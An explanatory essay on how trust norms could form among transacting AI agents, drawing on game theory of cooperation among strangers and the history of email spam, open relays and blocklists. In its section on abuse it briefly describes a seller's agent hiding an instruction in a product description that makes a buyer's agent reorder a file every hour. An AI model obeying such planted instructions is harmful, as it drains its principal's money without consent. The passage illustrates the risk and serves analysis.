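# How trust norms might emerge among AI agents that transact with each other

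## What trust between transacting agents requires

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or sending messages, on someone's behalf. Companies have begun to give agents budgets as well as tasks, and agents that belong to different people and companies now buy from, sell to and delegate work to one another, often without having dealt with each other before. Human strangers who trade rely on shopfronts, card networks, courts and gossip in the trade, usually without noticing. Most of these supports developed around human buyers. A trust norm is a shared expectation about how to behave towards counterparties that persists because breaches have consequences. How such norms might form among agents is an open question, and much of the useful evidence comes from email, whose users and operators have faced a similar problem for decades.

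### An order for a $40 dataset

Suppose a freight company tells its agent to forecast delays at three ports. The agent lacks recent data, so it searches for some and finds a seller's agent offering a file of ship arrival times for $40. Neither the agents nor their companies have dealt with each other before. The buyer's agent asks for terms, gets a price and a description, pays, and then receives the file. No person has to look at any of this until the forecast is done.

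An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its operator is whoever runs it. The freight company is the principal of the buyer's agent, and a cloud platform is the operator. The data company is both principal and operator of its own agent. The difference matters once something goes wrong, because the platform holds the logs and can switch the buyer's agent off, while the freight company holds the money.

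Each party to a transaction needs to authenticate the other, which means checking that it is who or what it says it is. A message that claims to come from a freight company's agent could come from an unrelated script. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), a paper for Nordic merchants, splits the seller's problem into three questions: which agent this is, for whom it acts, and whether that party really told it to place the order. Birch adds that the buyer's agent must vet the merchant too, and expects agents to be much stricter than people about a misspelt web address or a missing tax number. But CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports that scammers now use AI to make convincing copies of real shops, and that shopping agents often fail to tell the copies from the originals.

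Even perfect authentication does not show that an agent is honest, because a cheat can hold a valid credential in its own name. Birch also observes that if an agent's authority traces back to a shell company, its credential can be properly signed and still not identify any real person.

The seller also needs to know who authorized the buyer's agent and what the agent may do. An instruction to forecast port delays may or may not include permission to spend $40 on data, and the seller cannot tell from the order alone. One way to solve this is to write the permission in a form that software can check. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026), a paper from a company that sells such a system, gives a sample permission for a buying agent. It allows orders at one shop's address but forbids access to the shop's administrative pages. It caps the value of each payment, limits the agent to twenty actions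 an hour between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and lapses after three months unless the issuer revokes it sooner. It also forbids the agent to pass its authority on.

Many agents will pass their authority on to other agents. A freight company's agent, for example, might hand a purchase to a specialist purchasing agent that another firm runs. The seller would then deal only with the last agent in a delegation chain, the sequence in which authority passes from a principal to an agent and on to further agents. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a post on the blog of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, the open body that writes most internet protocol standards), gives an everyday example. A diner's agent asks a booking service's agent to reserve a table, and the second agent needs the diner's credentials to do it. The post does not settle how the diner could limit what the second agent learns.

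Delivery also requires trust, because the buyer's agent cannot judge the arrival times without seeing them, and once it has seen them it has a copy and no further need to pay. Either the buyer has to pay first or the seller has to deliver first. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how software projects for blockchain-based agents responded to problems that developers had reported, and found that they usually fixed payment failures by withholding the service until the payment had settled. This protects the seller but leaves the buyer with the risk that the file is stale, invented or empty, and no credential removes that risk. Knowing how the seller has behaved before would help, as would some assurance that it stands to lose by cheating.

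If the file does turn out to be invented, someone must bear the loss. Accountability means being able to trace an action to someone who must answer for it. As Birch points out, agents have no money or liabilities of their own, so a legal entity stands behind each one and there is, in principle, always someone to pursue. It is less clear who that should be. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which summarises research with the analytics firm Artemis, lists the candidates when an agent's purchase goes wrong: the person who set the task, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model, and the merchant. Existing law does not settle which of them is liable. The rules for disputing card payments were written for single, identifiable orders placed at a human pace, and they fit badly where agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour. Suing a foreign company over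 a $40 order would also cost more than it could recover, so a legal right to the money back does little for the freight company unless a cheaper remedy exists.

In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, names three requirements for trust: verifiable identity, a defined scope of authorization, and accountability that includes the power to withdraw an agent's authority. These cover well what a merchant needs to know about a buyer. They do less to address the buyer's main worry, since a seller with a verified name and full authority can still sell a bad file. Accountability helps with that only by deterring sellers, which requires someone willing to act on the record of the transaction.

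Abuse covers more than failing to deliver. It means using access that a counterparty has opened for ordinary dealings to cause losses it never agreed to. The buyer's agent could request ten thousand free samples and reassemble the dataset from them. The seller's agent could hide an instruction in its product description that makes the buyer's agent order the file again every hour. Each could do this under its real name, using correctly formed messages.

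### Norms, conventions, standards and laws

Discussions of trust among agents often conflate several kinds of rule that are fairly distinct in email. A convention is a habit that people keep because others keep it, and nobody gains by departing from it. Marking quoted lines in a reply with a ">" sign is a convention. A norm is a rule that somebody can gain by breaking, and it lasts only while breaches are punished. Early network users had a norm against sending bulk advertisements to strangers, and those who broke it drew angry complaints and sometimes lost their accounts.

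A standard is a written technical specification that parties may adopt. SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, specifies how one mail server passes a message to another, and a server that sends only fraudulent mail can comply with it fully. A law binds people whether or not they adopt it, and a state enforces it. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 requires commercial senders in the United States to honour opt-out requests. It does not require them to ask permission first, so it allows a lot of mail that violated the older norm.

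Trade between agents already has some shared rules. Almost everyone who pays by x402, a payment protocol for software, settles in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, put USDC's share at 99.6% of the value paid. This looks like a convention, because any widely accepted token would work and it helps to use the one that others use. The protocol itself is a standard, and contract law applies to the companies behind the agents. A norm would be something like an expectation that sellers refund buyers when a file doesn't match its description, with sellers who refuse losing business. Norms are harder to create by publishing a document than conventions, standards or laws are.

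### What the current protocols cover

Three protocols handle much of the mechanics of an order like the freight company's. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, gives an agent a uniform way to find and use outside tools, such as a database or a calendar. A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, gives agents from different makers a common way to describe what they can do and to pass tasks and messages to each other. x402 makes payment part of a web request. The server replies with a price, and the software making the request sends it again with a signed payment attached.

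MCP, A2A and x402 don't give either side a way to judge whether the other is trustworthy. MCP and A2A allow for authentication, but confirming an agent's identity doesn't show how it has behaved in the past. The freight company's agent could look up port codes through MCP, agree terms through A2A and pay through x402, with every message valid, and still receive an empty file.

The payment step shows how narrow the coverage is. When the buyer's agent signs, an intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the network fee, all without human review. The record has the same form whether an agent, a scheduled script or a load test made the payment, and Hodge notes that the protocol "wasn’t built to answer" who is responsible for the payment. Agent owners can declare themselves in public registries, but most do not, and nobody verifies the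 declarations.

### How much agents transact

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis on x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that the exchange Coinbase incubated. The total number of these payments had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. This large count is misleading because more than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents.

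*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the sources and destinations of the money in 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million in all, over the 280 days to late June 2026. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop of wallets. Another 64% passed between wallets in one linked cluster, usually because the same source had funded them. Some of those clusters may be honest platforms that keep their customers' accounts, but their internal transfers are not evidence of trade between independent parties. The remaining 15% went to recipients outside the payer's cluster. The value of independent trade could be anywhere from $188,000, the sum that demonstrably reached an identified service, to $20.3 million.

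Hodge used a different method and also got small numbers. He took x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025 and removed self-payments and other suspicious flows, which left $25.6 million of likely commerce. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. He assumes that a real agent varies what it pays, and acknowledges that his test would therefore miss an agent that repeatedly buys the same thing from the same seller.

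Agents also shop for consumers, and these orders are larger. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate by Ndidi Oteh, chief executive of the consultancy Accenture Song, that agents made less than 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026 and could make 10% the next year. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026) reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders with merchants served by Forter, a fraud-prevention company, as in the previous peak season, at an average of $218. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites figures showing that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle the transaction.

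Forter's data are relevant to identifying the other party in a transaction. In the last week of November, agents placed 80% of their orders through shops' ordinary pages, filling in the forms as a person would, and the other 20% through a protocol made for agents. In early September, only 15% had come through ordinary pages. In between, Meta released Muse, a shopping agent that uses ordinary pages and soon placed about half of all the agent orders Forter saw. So the share of orders placed through a dedicated channel fell while the number of orders rose sharply. Forter also warns shops that rules meant to stop hostile bots turn these customers away.

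Most of this activity does not yet resemble the dataset order, in which two agents meet as strangers. A consumer's agent usually deals with a shop's website, not another agent. On Base, Ling and colleagues found separate clusters of wallets, each paying a single hub. Money almost never flowed back from the hubs, and the forty largest recipients shared hardly any payers. An ordinary billing network can have the same structure, so the pattern does not prove wrongdoing. It does mean that few buyers are choosing among many sellers yet, and a seller's reputation will matter little until more of them do.

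### Why email is the comparison

In the World Economic Forum article, Shikiar compares agents to online shops before web encryption and American payment cards before chips. Card networks, though, admit their members by contract and can decide in advance who bears a loss. According to Birch, Mastercard is taking this approach with agents by allowing only registered ones to transact. Two agents that find each other on the open internet have no shared network to set such rules.

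Email has no membership either. Anyone who runs a server can write to any address. A message costs its sender next to nothing, and the recipient or the recipient's provider has to sort it. Much of the mail worth having comes from strangers, so a provider cannot refuse everyone it does not know. Those conditions produced spam, and they also hold for the dataset order. Anyone can set up an agent, and a query costs very little to send. Even a query that carries a payment can be cheap to send. Ling and colleagues calculate that the network fees for all 136.7 million payments in their study came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid them.

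Money is also the clearest difference between agents and email. A junk message usually wastes a few seconds of the recipient's time, while the freight company loses $40 and may then plan a week of shipping around made-up arrival times.

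## What theory says about trust among strangers

Game theorists have long studied how traders can stay honest when no court will enforce their agreements. They usually start with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The game simplifies the dataset order, where the buyer pays first and only the seller can then cheat, but it suits longer dealings in which either side can cheat.

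### Two traders who keep meeting

Two honest players each earn R. A player who cheats an honest partner earns T, the temptation, and leaves the partner with S. If both cheat, each earns P. The payoffs rank T > R > P > S, and the examples below use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In a single trade both players cheat, because cheating earns 5 instead of 3 against an honest partner and 1 instead of 0 against a cheating one.

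The calculation changes if the players expect to meet again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value now of one unit of payoff in the next round. It is lower when rounds are further apart or the relationship is more likely to end. For a perfectly patient player, δ = 0.9 means each round has a 10% chance of being the last.

Suppose that both players deal honestly until one of them cheats, and that both cheat forever after that. Honesty then earns R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating now earns T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well when

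R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

and multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the example payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A cheater gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.5, the discounted value of those losses adds up to 2, the same as the gain.

This result holds only if the same two players keep meeting, each sees what the other did, and they don't know which round will be the last. If they did know, neither would have a reason to be honest in that round, so neither would have anything to protect in the round before, and so on back to the start. A freight company that buys one file from a seller it will never use again meets none of these conditions.

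### Partners who change

Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) examines whether a whole community can punish cheating when the same two people rarely meet twice. Pei's lecture slides, *Lecture 16* (2023), give a compact version of the model. Players pair off at random each round, don't learn whom they are facing, and see only their own trades. Each player deals honestly until a partner cheats, and from then on cheats everyone. Cheating therefore spreads from player to player and eventually gets back to the one who started it. If players are patient enough, that prospect outweighs the gain from cheating.

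Victims may not want to pass the punishment on. A player who is cheated in the first round has reason to think only one other player has started cheating. If she cheats her next partner, she speeds up a breakdown in cooperation that will later hurt her too, so she may prefer to stay honest. But if victims stay honest, the original cheat has little to fear. Kandori's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that an honest player loses so much against a cheat that anyone who knows there are cheats would rather cheat than risk that loss. Pei points out that this loss has to become implausibly large as the population grows, and that one accidental defection ends cooperation for good.

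Glenn Ellison fixed much of this in 1994 by adding amnesties. In his version, which Pei also describes, all players see the same random signal after each round, and it determines whether they all forgive. Because the punishment is milder, victims lose less when it spreads and are more willing to start it. It is still harsh enough to keep sufficiently patient players honest. Cooperation is then possible whatever the exact gains and losses, and it survives a small rate of independent mistakes.

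How rare errors must be depends on the size of the market. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) notes that Ellison's result, that anonymous players can sustain cooperation, holds when errors become rare faster than the population grows. It also cites a proof by Friedman that anonymous players cannot sustain any cooperation in a market so large that somebody errs in nearly every round. An open market of software agents would surely be that large.

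The dataset order also differs from the prisoner's dilemma in a way that makes contagion harder to start. In Pei's game, a seller chooses high or low effort and a buyer chooses whether to trust. A good sale is worth 1 to each side, while a bad one gives the seller 2 and loses the buyer 1. A buyer whom one seller has just cheated still expects the next seller to be honest, so she would only lose out by refusing to buy. She keeps buying, and punishment never begins. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) proved that large communities of very patient players can overcome this problem. In their construction, as Pei explains it, all sellers do good work for a long stretch, then all do bad work for a fixed period while buyers go on buying, and then return to good work. Buyers who met a cheat early on start refusing when the bad period begins, since refusing then saves them money. The proof shows that this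 is possible in theory, but it's hard to imagine companies agreeing to a period of deliberately bad service.

In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of this literature, Wolitzky (2022) argues that communities should not rely on collective punishment. When a model includes a little uncertainty about what kinds of players are in the population, communities need to punish the individual who cheated, which requires a lot of information and communication. A second theorem in Kandori's paper similarly shows that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically.

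### A record keeper in place of memory

Someone has to keep those labels, and *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how the merchants of medieval Europe might have done it. The model starts with a community in which everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. When a trader cheats, the next honest trader he meets cheats him in return, and he must accept this for one round to regain his standing. With the example payoffs, a cheat gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, when he earns 0 instead of 3. Honesty therefore requires 3δ ≥ 2, or a δ of at least about 0.67. This threshold is higher than 0.5 because the punishment lasts only one round, but the system works even if no two traders ever meet twice.

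Milgrom and colleagues show that if no two traders meet again and nobody can learn about a partner's past, everyone cheats at every opportunity.

Their solution is a judge, the "law merchant", who keeps records and settles disputes but cannot force anyone to pay. Before a trade, each party can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record. A party who paid for this check and is then cheated can appeal, at a further cost. The judge establishes the truth and awards damages. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records it, and after that nobody will deal honestly with him. Traders have a selfish reason to pay for the check, because without it they cannot appeal, and a trader known to have skipped it is an easy target.

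If the profit from one honest trade is 1 and the fee for a check is Q, a trader in good standing can expect future trade worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ). Damages must cost a cheat at least as much as he gained and be large enough to make the victim's appeal worthwhile. But if they cost the cheat more than his future trade is worth, he will refuse to pay. These limits can be met even under surprisingly unfavorable conditions. In one of the paper's examples, a cheat takes seven times the profit of an honest trade, a check costs a third of that profit, an appeal costs three times the profit, and half of any compensation is lost before it reaches the victim. Traders still deal honestly at δ = 0.9.

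Small orders are a harder case, because reputation works for them only if appealing is very cheap. Suppose the data seller makes $10 on each honest sale and δ is 0.9. Its future trade is worth at most $90, so it would never pay more than that in damages. If an appeal costs the freight company $100 in staff time, it will not appeal, the judge will never hear about the invented file, and the seller's record will stay clean.

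Complaints also have to be truthful. Milgrom and colleagues assume a judge who always finds out what happened, whereas online markets mostly rely on the parties' word. Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other, and Wolitzky cites strong evidence that sellers retaliated against bad ratings in 2006 and 2007. In 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers received ratings.

A judge may also be corrupt. The paper considers one who threatens to invent an unpaid judgment unless a trader pays a bribe. Traders can refuse if each expects that paying once will bring the same demand in every later round, and the judge then gains nothing by asking. It is harder to stop a trader with a bad record from paying the judge to hide it, a problem the paper leaves unsolved. The model also covers only one trading centre. The paper notes that merchants could have cheated at a smaller fair and returned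 to the Champagne fairs, the leading international market of the 13th century, with their standing intact. An AI agent with a bad record in one registry could likewise keep its standing in other registries that don't see that record.

Historians dispute the medieval example. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions rather than private judges enforced contracts at the fairs. The conditions derived from the model remain valid because they follow from algebra, but the fairs are poor evidence that a record keeper can work without state backing.

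### When a cheat can return under a new name

All these records work only if a cheat keeps the same name. On the internet, a cheat can easily take a new name and then look exactly like an honest newcomer.

Suppose that traders trust newcomers and that joining the market costs a fee F. A cheat gains T − R now and pays F in the next round to start again with a clean record. That fee is worth δF today, so honesty needs

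F ≥ (T − R)/δ.

At δ = 0.9, the example payoffs require a fee F of at least 2/0.9, or about 2.2, which is large next to the 3 that an honest trade pays. If names are free, F is zero and no amount of patience will deter cheating. If P is what a party has without a deal, one honest trade improves on it by 2. That is less than the fee, so anyone who needs only a single trade will stay away.

Friedman and Resnick add that a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may shut out honest participants who are poor. They also consider a bond that participants forfeit if they misbehave. Honest participants could then keep their money, but someone with authority would have to decide who had misbehaved.

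Traders can sustain cooperation by distrusting newcomers. Friedman and Resnick model a market in which a fixed share of participants leaves each round and is replaced, and everyone can see the full history attached to every name. When names are permanent, traders can punish whoever cheated in the last round and cooperate almost completely. When new names are free, traders can still cooperate by making newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer deals honestly with an established trader, who is allowed to cheat the newcomer some of the time. Anyone who abandons a good name has to go through this again, which deters cheating as a fee would.

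Honest newcomers bear the loss because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. If full cooperation is worth 1 per round and a fraction a of participants is new each round, the average payoff is about 1 − a/(2 − a). The loss is about 5% with 10% turnover and about 18% with 30% turnover. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does appreciably better in a large market with occasional mistakes and turnover below 30%. Trusting newcomers by default until somebody cheats would not avoid the loss, because in a large market somebody has always cheated already.

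As examples of dues, the paper mentions eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, and collectors of Magic cards who expected the trader without a reputation to post his card first. Among agents, a new data seller might have to deliver its file before payment. Dues could be a much heavier burden for agents than for card collectors, because a company can create an agent for one job and delete it an hour later. If each agent had to earn its own reputation, nearly all agents would be newcomers at any given time, so reputation would probably have to belong to the principal or the operator instead.

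Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once per market. An intermediary checks the person's real identity, then uses a cryptographic blind signature to sign a new pseudonym without seeing it. Other traders learn that the pseudonym is its holder's only one, but not who the holder is. They distrust anyone who refuses to get such an identifier and can trust everyone else from the start.

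### One party under many names

A cheat can also pose as many parties at once by creating many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. A dishonest data seller could set up fifty fake buyers to praise its files, or answer a request for three independent quotes with quotes from three of its own agents.

Douceur (2002) argued in *The Sybil Attack* that participants in a large open network cannot, by themselves, prevent one participant from posing as many. If computers know each other only through messages and have no trusted authority, each can either test a stranger directly or rely on others who vouch for the stranger. Two strangers can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something together that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for one.

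Douceur shows that these tests achieve little. An attacker with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as a thousand participants, because if the weakest can pass a test once, the attacker can pass it a thousand times. Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can pass once, free its machines and pass again under another name, any number of times.

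Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a newcomer needs ten vouchers, ten colluding attackers can vouch for an unlimited number of invented identities. A lone attacker can also get invented identities accepted if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants, the attacker can split them into 100 groups of ten and present a different name to each group in turn. Each name then has ten honest vouchers, so the network accepts 100 identities from one machine.

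A central issuer changes this by making identities scarce. It can check something hard to duplicate, such as a passport or a company registration, and refuse a second application. Douceur points out that many systems already depend on an issuer implicitly. A storage network that identifies machines by their internet addresses relies on whoever assigns them, and a change in how those addresses are assigned can unintentionally remove the protection.

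An issuer's own checks can also be weak. Birch's shell company could pass a check of company registrations, and so could its nineteen sister companies. Agents make this harder because one principal may have good reasons to run hundreds of them. Limiting each agent to one identity would not help, since agents are easy to create. Counterparties need to know which agents answer to the same principal, so that they can count fifty favourable reviews from one company as one.

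### Who can make a standard spread

An identity scheme helps only if enough parties use it, and adopting it may not be worthwhile for an individual party. Suppose, for example, that a company values the delivery of all its email at 100 and that adopting a standard for signing messages would cost it 10. Its recipients are spread across mailbox providers in proportion to each provider's size.

If a company's mail is worth 100 to it and signing that mail costs 10, its decision to sign depends on how many mailboxes refuse unsigned mail. When a provider with 2% of mailboxes refuses it, the company loses only 2 by not signing, so it ignores the provider. When a provider with 30% refuses it, the company would lose 30, so it adopts signing. In general, a sender adopts signing when the share of mailboxes that refuse its unsigned mail is at least the cost of signing divided by the value of its mail,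 which here is 10%.

A provider above that threshold is a gatekeeper, a receiver or intermediary so large that others must meet its conditions to reach its users. Gmail, which later imposed requirements on bulk senders, is an example. The threshold is lower for senders whose mail is worth more. A retailer whose mail is worth 1,000 would sign to keep 1% of its readers, while a club whose mail is worth 20 would rather lose the gatekeeper's 30% than pay to sign. Five small providers with 2% each could just reach the company's threshold by acting together, but each would have to trust the others not to back out when users complained about missing mail. Small providers benefit once a gatekeeper has acted, because the company then signs the mail it sends them too, and their users lose less mail than before if they refuse unsigned messages.

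*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) explains why adoption of such protocols often fails to start. Each user compares a fixed cost of adoption with a benefit that grows as others adopt. For the earliest adopters, the cost would exceed the benefit, so everyone waits, even if all would be better off adopting together.

Authentication has an extra problem because Bob can't tell whether an unsigned message in Alice's name is a forgery or Alice just doesn't sign her mail. If he accepts such messages, signing protects neither of them from forgers, but if he rejects them, he loses contact with everyone who hasn't adopted signing. That lost contact, on top of the cost of the software, raises the tipping point for adoption. Ozment and Schechter suggest letting a domain publish a verifiable statement that it signs everything it sends. Bob could then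 reject unsigned mail from that domain and still hear from everybody else.

They also describe several ways to get past the tipping point, including mandates, subsidies, agreements among groups of users, and features that are useful from the first day. SSH, a secure way to log in to a remote computer, spread easily because an organisation got nearly all the benefit by adopting it internally. Card companies required online merchants to use HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol, but this mandate did not tip the rest of the web into adopting it. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for secure sites, against 40 million registered .com names.

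The same arithmetic applies to shops and agents. A small shop that turned away agents without credentials would lose orders without changing how agents behave, while a very large marketplace might get agents to carry credentials. An agent's operator may also be large enough to set terms for shops, since one shopping agent placed about half of all agent orders in Forter's data.

### What the models leave out

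These results identify behaviour that would last once everyone expected it, but not how a population comes to behave that way. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, universal cheating is also stable at any value of δ, since nobody gains by being the only honest trader. The payoffs alone therefore cannot determine which pattern a new population of agents will settle into. The models also assume that players weigh the future correctly, an assumption that experiments with language models can test.

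Observation is also less reliable than most of these models assume. Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement*, note that the classic work, including Kandori's, excludes noise. Suppose that in each round of the two-trader example, an honest trade has a chance e of looking like a cheat, perhaps because a port published wrong arrival times and the seller passed them on. Traders who never forgive will then end a good relationship by accident. Their gain over constant cheating falls from 2/(1 − δ) to 2/(1 − δ(1 − e)). At δ = 0.9 and an error rate of 5%, it drops from 20 to about 13.8, a loss of nearly a third, even though nobody has cheated. Forgiving some apparent cheating recovers part of this loss but makes real cheating more attractive.

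An AI agent's behaviour can change overnight while its name stays the same, a problem that was less relevant to models of human traders. An operator may replace the model behind an agent or edit its instructions, and a thousand good deliveries by the old version are then little evidence of how the new one will behave. Friedman and Resnick mention a similar case, a model by Tadelis in which skilled traders can sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes names less informative but not worthless.

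How much a software update matters depends on what a reputation is used for. If the reputation gives the principal something to lose, it can survive the update, because the same company still wants to protect its name. If buyers use it to judge an agent's competence, the update makes the record out of date. Updates also break the assumption behind Ellison's amnesties that mistakes are rare and independent of one another. A faulty update to a widely used model could make thousands of agents fail in the same way at once, and they would keep failing after every amnesty until someone fixed the model.

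## How email users and operators responded to spam

Email users and operators tried to control abuse through public complaint, disconnection, shared lists of offenders, computational work required of senders, legislation and filtering. Complaint was enough when the network was small and its managers could identify every sender, but it failed once anyone could join.

### The 1978 DEC mailing

In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), sent an advertisement to about 400 users of the ARPANET, the US government research network that preceded the internet. He and a colleague had copied most of the addresses from the network's printed directory. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* reproduces the message and some of the replies. The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the network, called the mailing a "flagrant violation"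 of the rule that the ARPANET was for government business only, and complained to Thuerk's boss. In its notice, the agency also acknowledged that it depended on sponsors and contacts at each site to enforce the rule.

Users disagreed about what the rule should be. Jake Feinler, who forwarded the agency's notice, argued that advertising gave companies on the network an unfair advantage over those without access. She added that if users did not discourage such advertising themselves, they would end up with controls that were a nuisance to everyone. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, first replied that he wouldn't have minded the message, but he changed his mind when he saw its enormous list of addresses.

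Thuerk told Datamation that the mailing led to $10 million to $12 million in sales over several years. But he never repeated it, because the agency had threatened to take measures if he did. The agency knew who he was and where he worked, and it could cut off his access. Templeton thinks the reaction to the mailing probably kept spam away for many years. The ban on commercial use must have helped too, since few people on the network had anything to sell.

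Crocker (2025) argues in *Why is there (still) spam...?* that accountability was easier in the early days of email because the community was small and closed. Technology for checking identity contributed little since, as he points out, senders could always put any name they liked in the "From" line.

### The green card postings

On April 12, 1994, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, immigration lawyers in Arizona, posted an ad to about 6,000 newsgroups (Usenet discussion boards) offering help with the US green card lottery. Washington Technology's *Death of a Culture?* (1994) reports that readers sent more than 35,000 replies, most of them angry, and that systems crashed about a dozen times.

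Most of that anger landed on the firm's internet provider, a small company called Internet Direct. *Green Card Ad file (long!)* (Burk, 1994) includes its notices to customers, which describe a workload five times its previous peak and delays to everyone's mail. Internet Direct disabled the lawyers' accounts, and they threatened to sue it for $250,000. Its user agreement prohibited advertising without consent, but they argued they had never signed it. According to a network administrator in the same file, another provider had cut Canter off for the same thing less than three months earlier. Techdirt's *Usenet Has To Figure Out How To Deal With Spam* quotes a third provider, Netcom, which cancelled his service because he had ignored Usenet's codes of behaviour.

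Thuerk had one employer and one network, whereas Canter could buy access from another provider, much as a cheat can return to a market under a new name. The postings also seem to have made money, since some replies came from people who wanted green cards and the couple later claimed to have made $100,000.

Canter lost his licence to practise law in Tennessee three years after the postings. The notice from the Tennessee Board of Professional Responsibility (1997) lists the mass advertisement as one ground for disbarring him, along with neglecting clients and misappropriating money, so it is weak evidence that the advertisement alone would have led to his disbarment.

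### How relaying became misconduct

An open relay is a mail server that accepts mail from anyone and forwards it to anyone. Running one was normal and considerate in the early 1990s. RIPE, an association of European network operators, explains in a code of practice that relaying made email robust, because a server with better routing information could correct another server's mistakes. In Salon's *A spam cop goes AWOL* (2001), a veteran administrator recalled getting "funny looks" for running a mail server that wasn't an open relay.

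Spamhaus' *The return of the open relays* (2013), a history by a group that publishes lists of spam sources, describes how spammers took advantage of this. Around 1997, Cyber Promotions began sending advertisements on a massive scale from its own servers. When administrators blocked those servers, the company started sending through other companies' relays without permission. A spammer could give a relay one copy of a message and a long list of recipients, and the relay would send the message to all of them. The relay's owner paid for the traffic and cleaned up afterwards, and inexperienced recipients blamed the owner for the spam.

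Closing a relay made it harder for employees to send mail through the company server from home, and some mail software needed an unofficial patch. Administrators argued "loudly, and at great length" about whether closing relays was necessary, according to a history on CircleID.

Opinion then moved so far that RIPE's code calls relaying mail for unauthorised people "quite improper" and requires internet providers to disconnect any customer who runs an open relay until the customer fixes it. Providers may give someone who sends spam one warning, but they must close the account after a second offence within six months and should stop the same person from immediately opening another. They must also keep records to identify which customer was using a given network address at a given time.

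The code also covers customers who have customers of their own. A provider may leave it to a large customer to discipline its users, but remains accountable to the wider community for making sure it does. Two identical reports count as evidence of bulk mailing, but to guard against false accusations, the provider must consider whether the complainants colluded or forged the reports, and must let the accused customer respond. The IETF published similar technical advice in *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (Lindberg, 1999), which was meant to help if enough mail servers followed it.

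Hoffman (2002), in *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*, measured how quickly practice changed. For each of five surveys for the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association, he randomly picked 500 mail servers from those used by subscribers to the consortium's mailing lists. He then used a program to try to relay a message unrelated to the server through each one, and counted the messages that arrived.

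| Survey | Servers that relayed the message |
|---|---|
| January 1998 | 51.8% |
| July 1998 | 36.4% |
| July 1999 | 17.6% |
| January 2001 | 6.4% |
| August 2002 | under 1% |

The sample probably makes the change look faster than it was, since subscribers to an email trade group's lists were likely to know about the problem. Spamhaus reports that the number of active open relays across the internet kept growing through 2001, then levelled off at 200,000 to 250,000 in 2002 before falling. By its account, open relays were no longer an important route for spam by 2005 or 2006.

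### Blocklists

Blocklists gave administrators a reason to close their relays, and thousands did so without ever having read a code of practice. A blocklist is a list of network addresses that its publisher considers sources of spam or open to abuse. A mail server can check the address of each incoming connection against the list in a fraction of a second and refuse the mail if the address is listed.

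The best-known early list came from the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), led by the engineer Paul Vixie. *What Larry Doesn't Get* (Post, 2000) describes it as a group boycott. MAPS listed addresses it believed were helping spammers, including open relays, and subscribing providers could discard all mail to and from those addresses. Providers too small to influence senders alone could do so together, because a listed sender lost access to all of their users at once.

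Subscribers also had a selfish reason to take part, since using the list immediately reduced their own spam. This avoids the problem in models of community punishment that victims may prefer not to punish. According to notes from a discussion with Vixie at Harvard's Berkman Center, providers with the software for one list could easily subscribe to a second.

According to Spamhaus, once a company's open relay was listed, recipients usually began rejecting its legitimate mail, and its administrator found out why, closed the relay and asked the list to remove the address. Makers of mail software also changed their default settings so that new servers were closed from the start. Nobody has separated the effect of the lists from that of the new defaults, but the defaults would have done little about servers already running.

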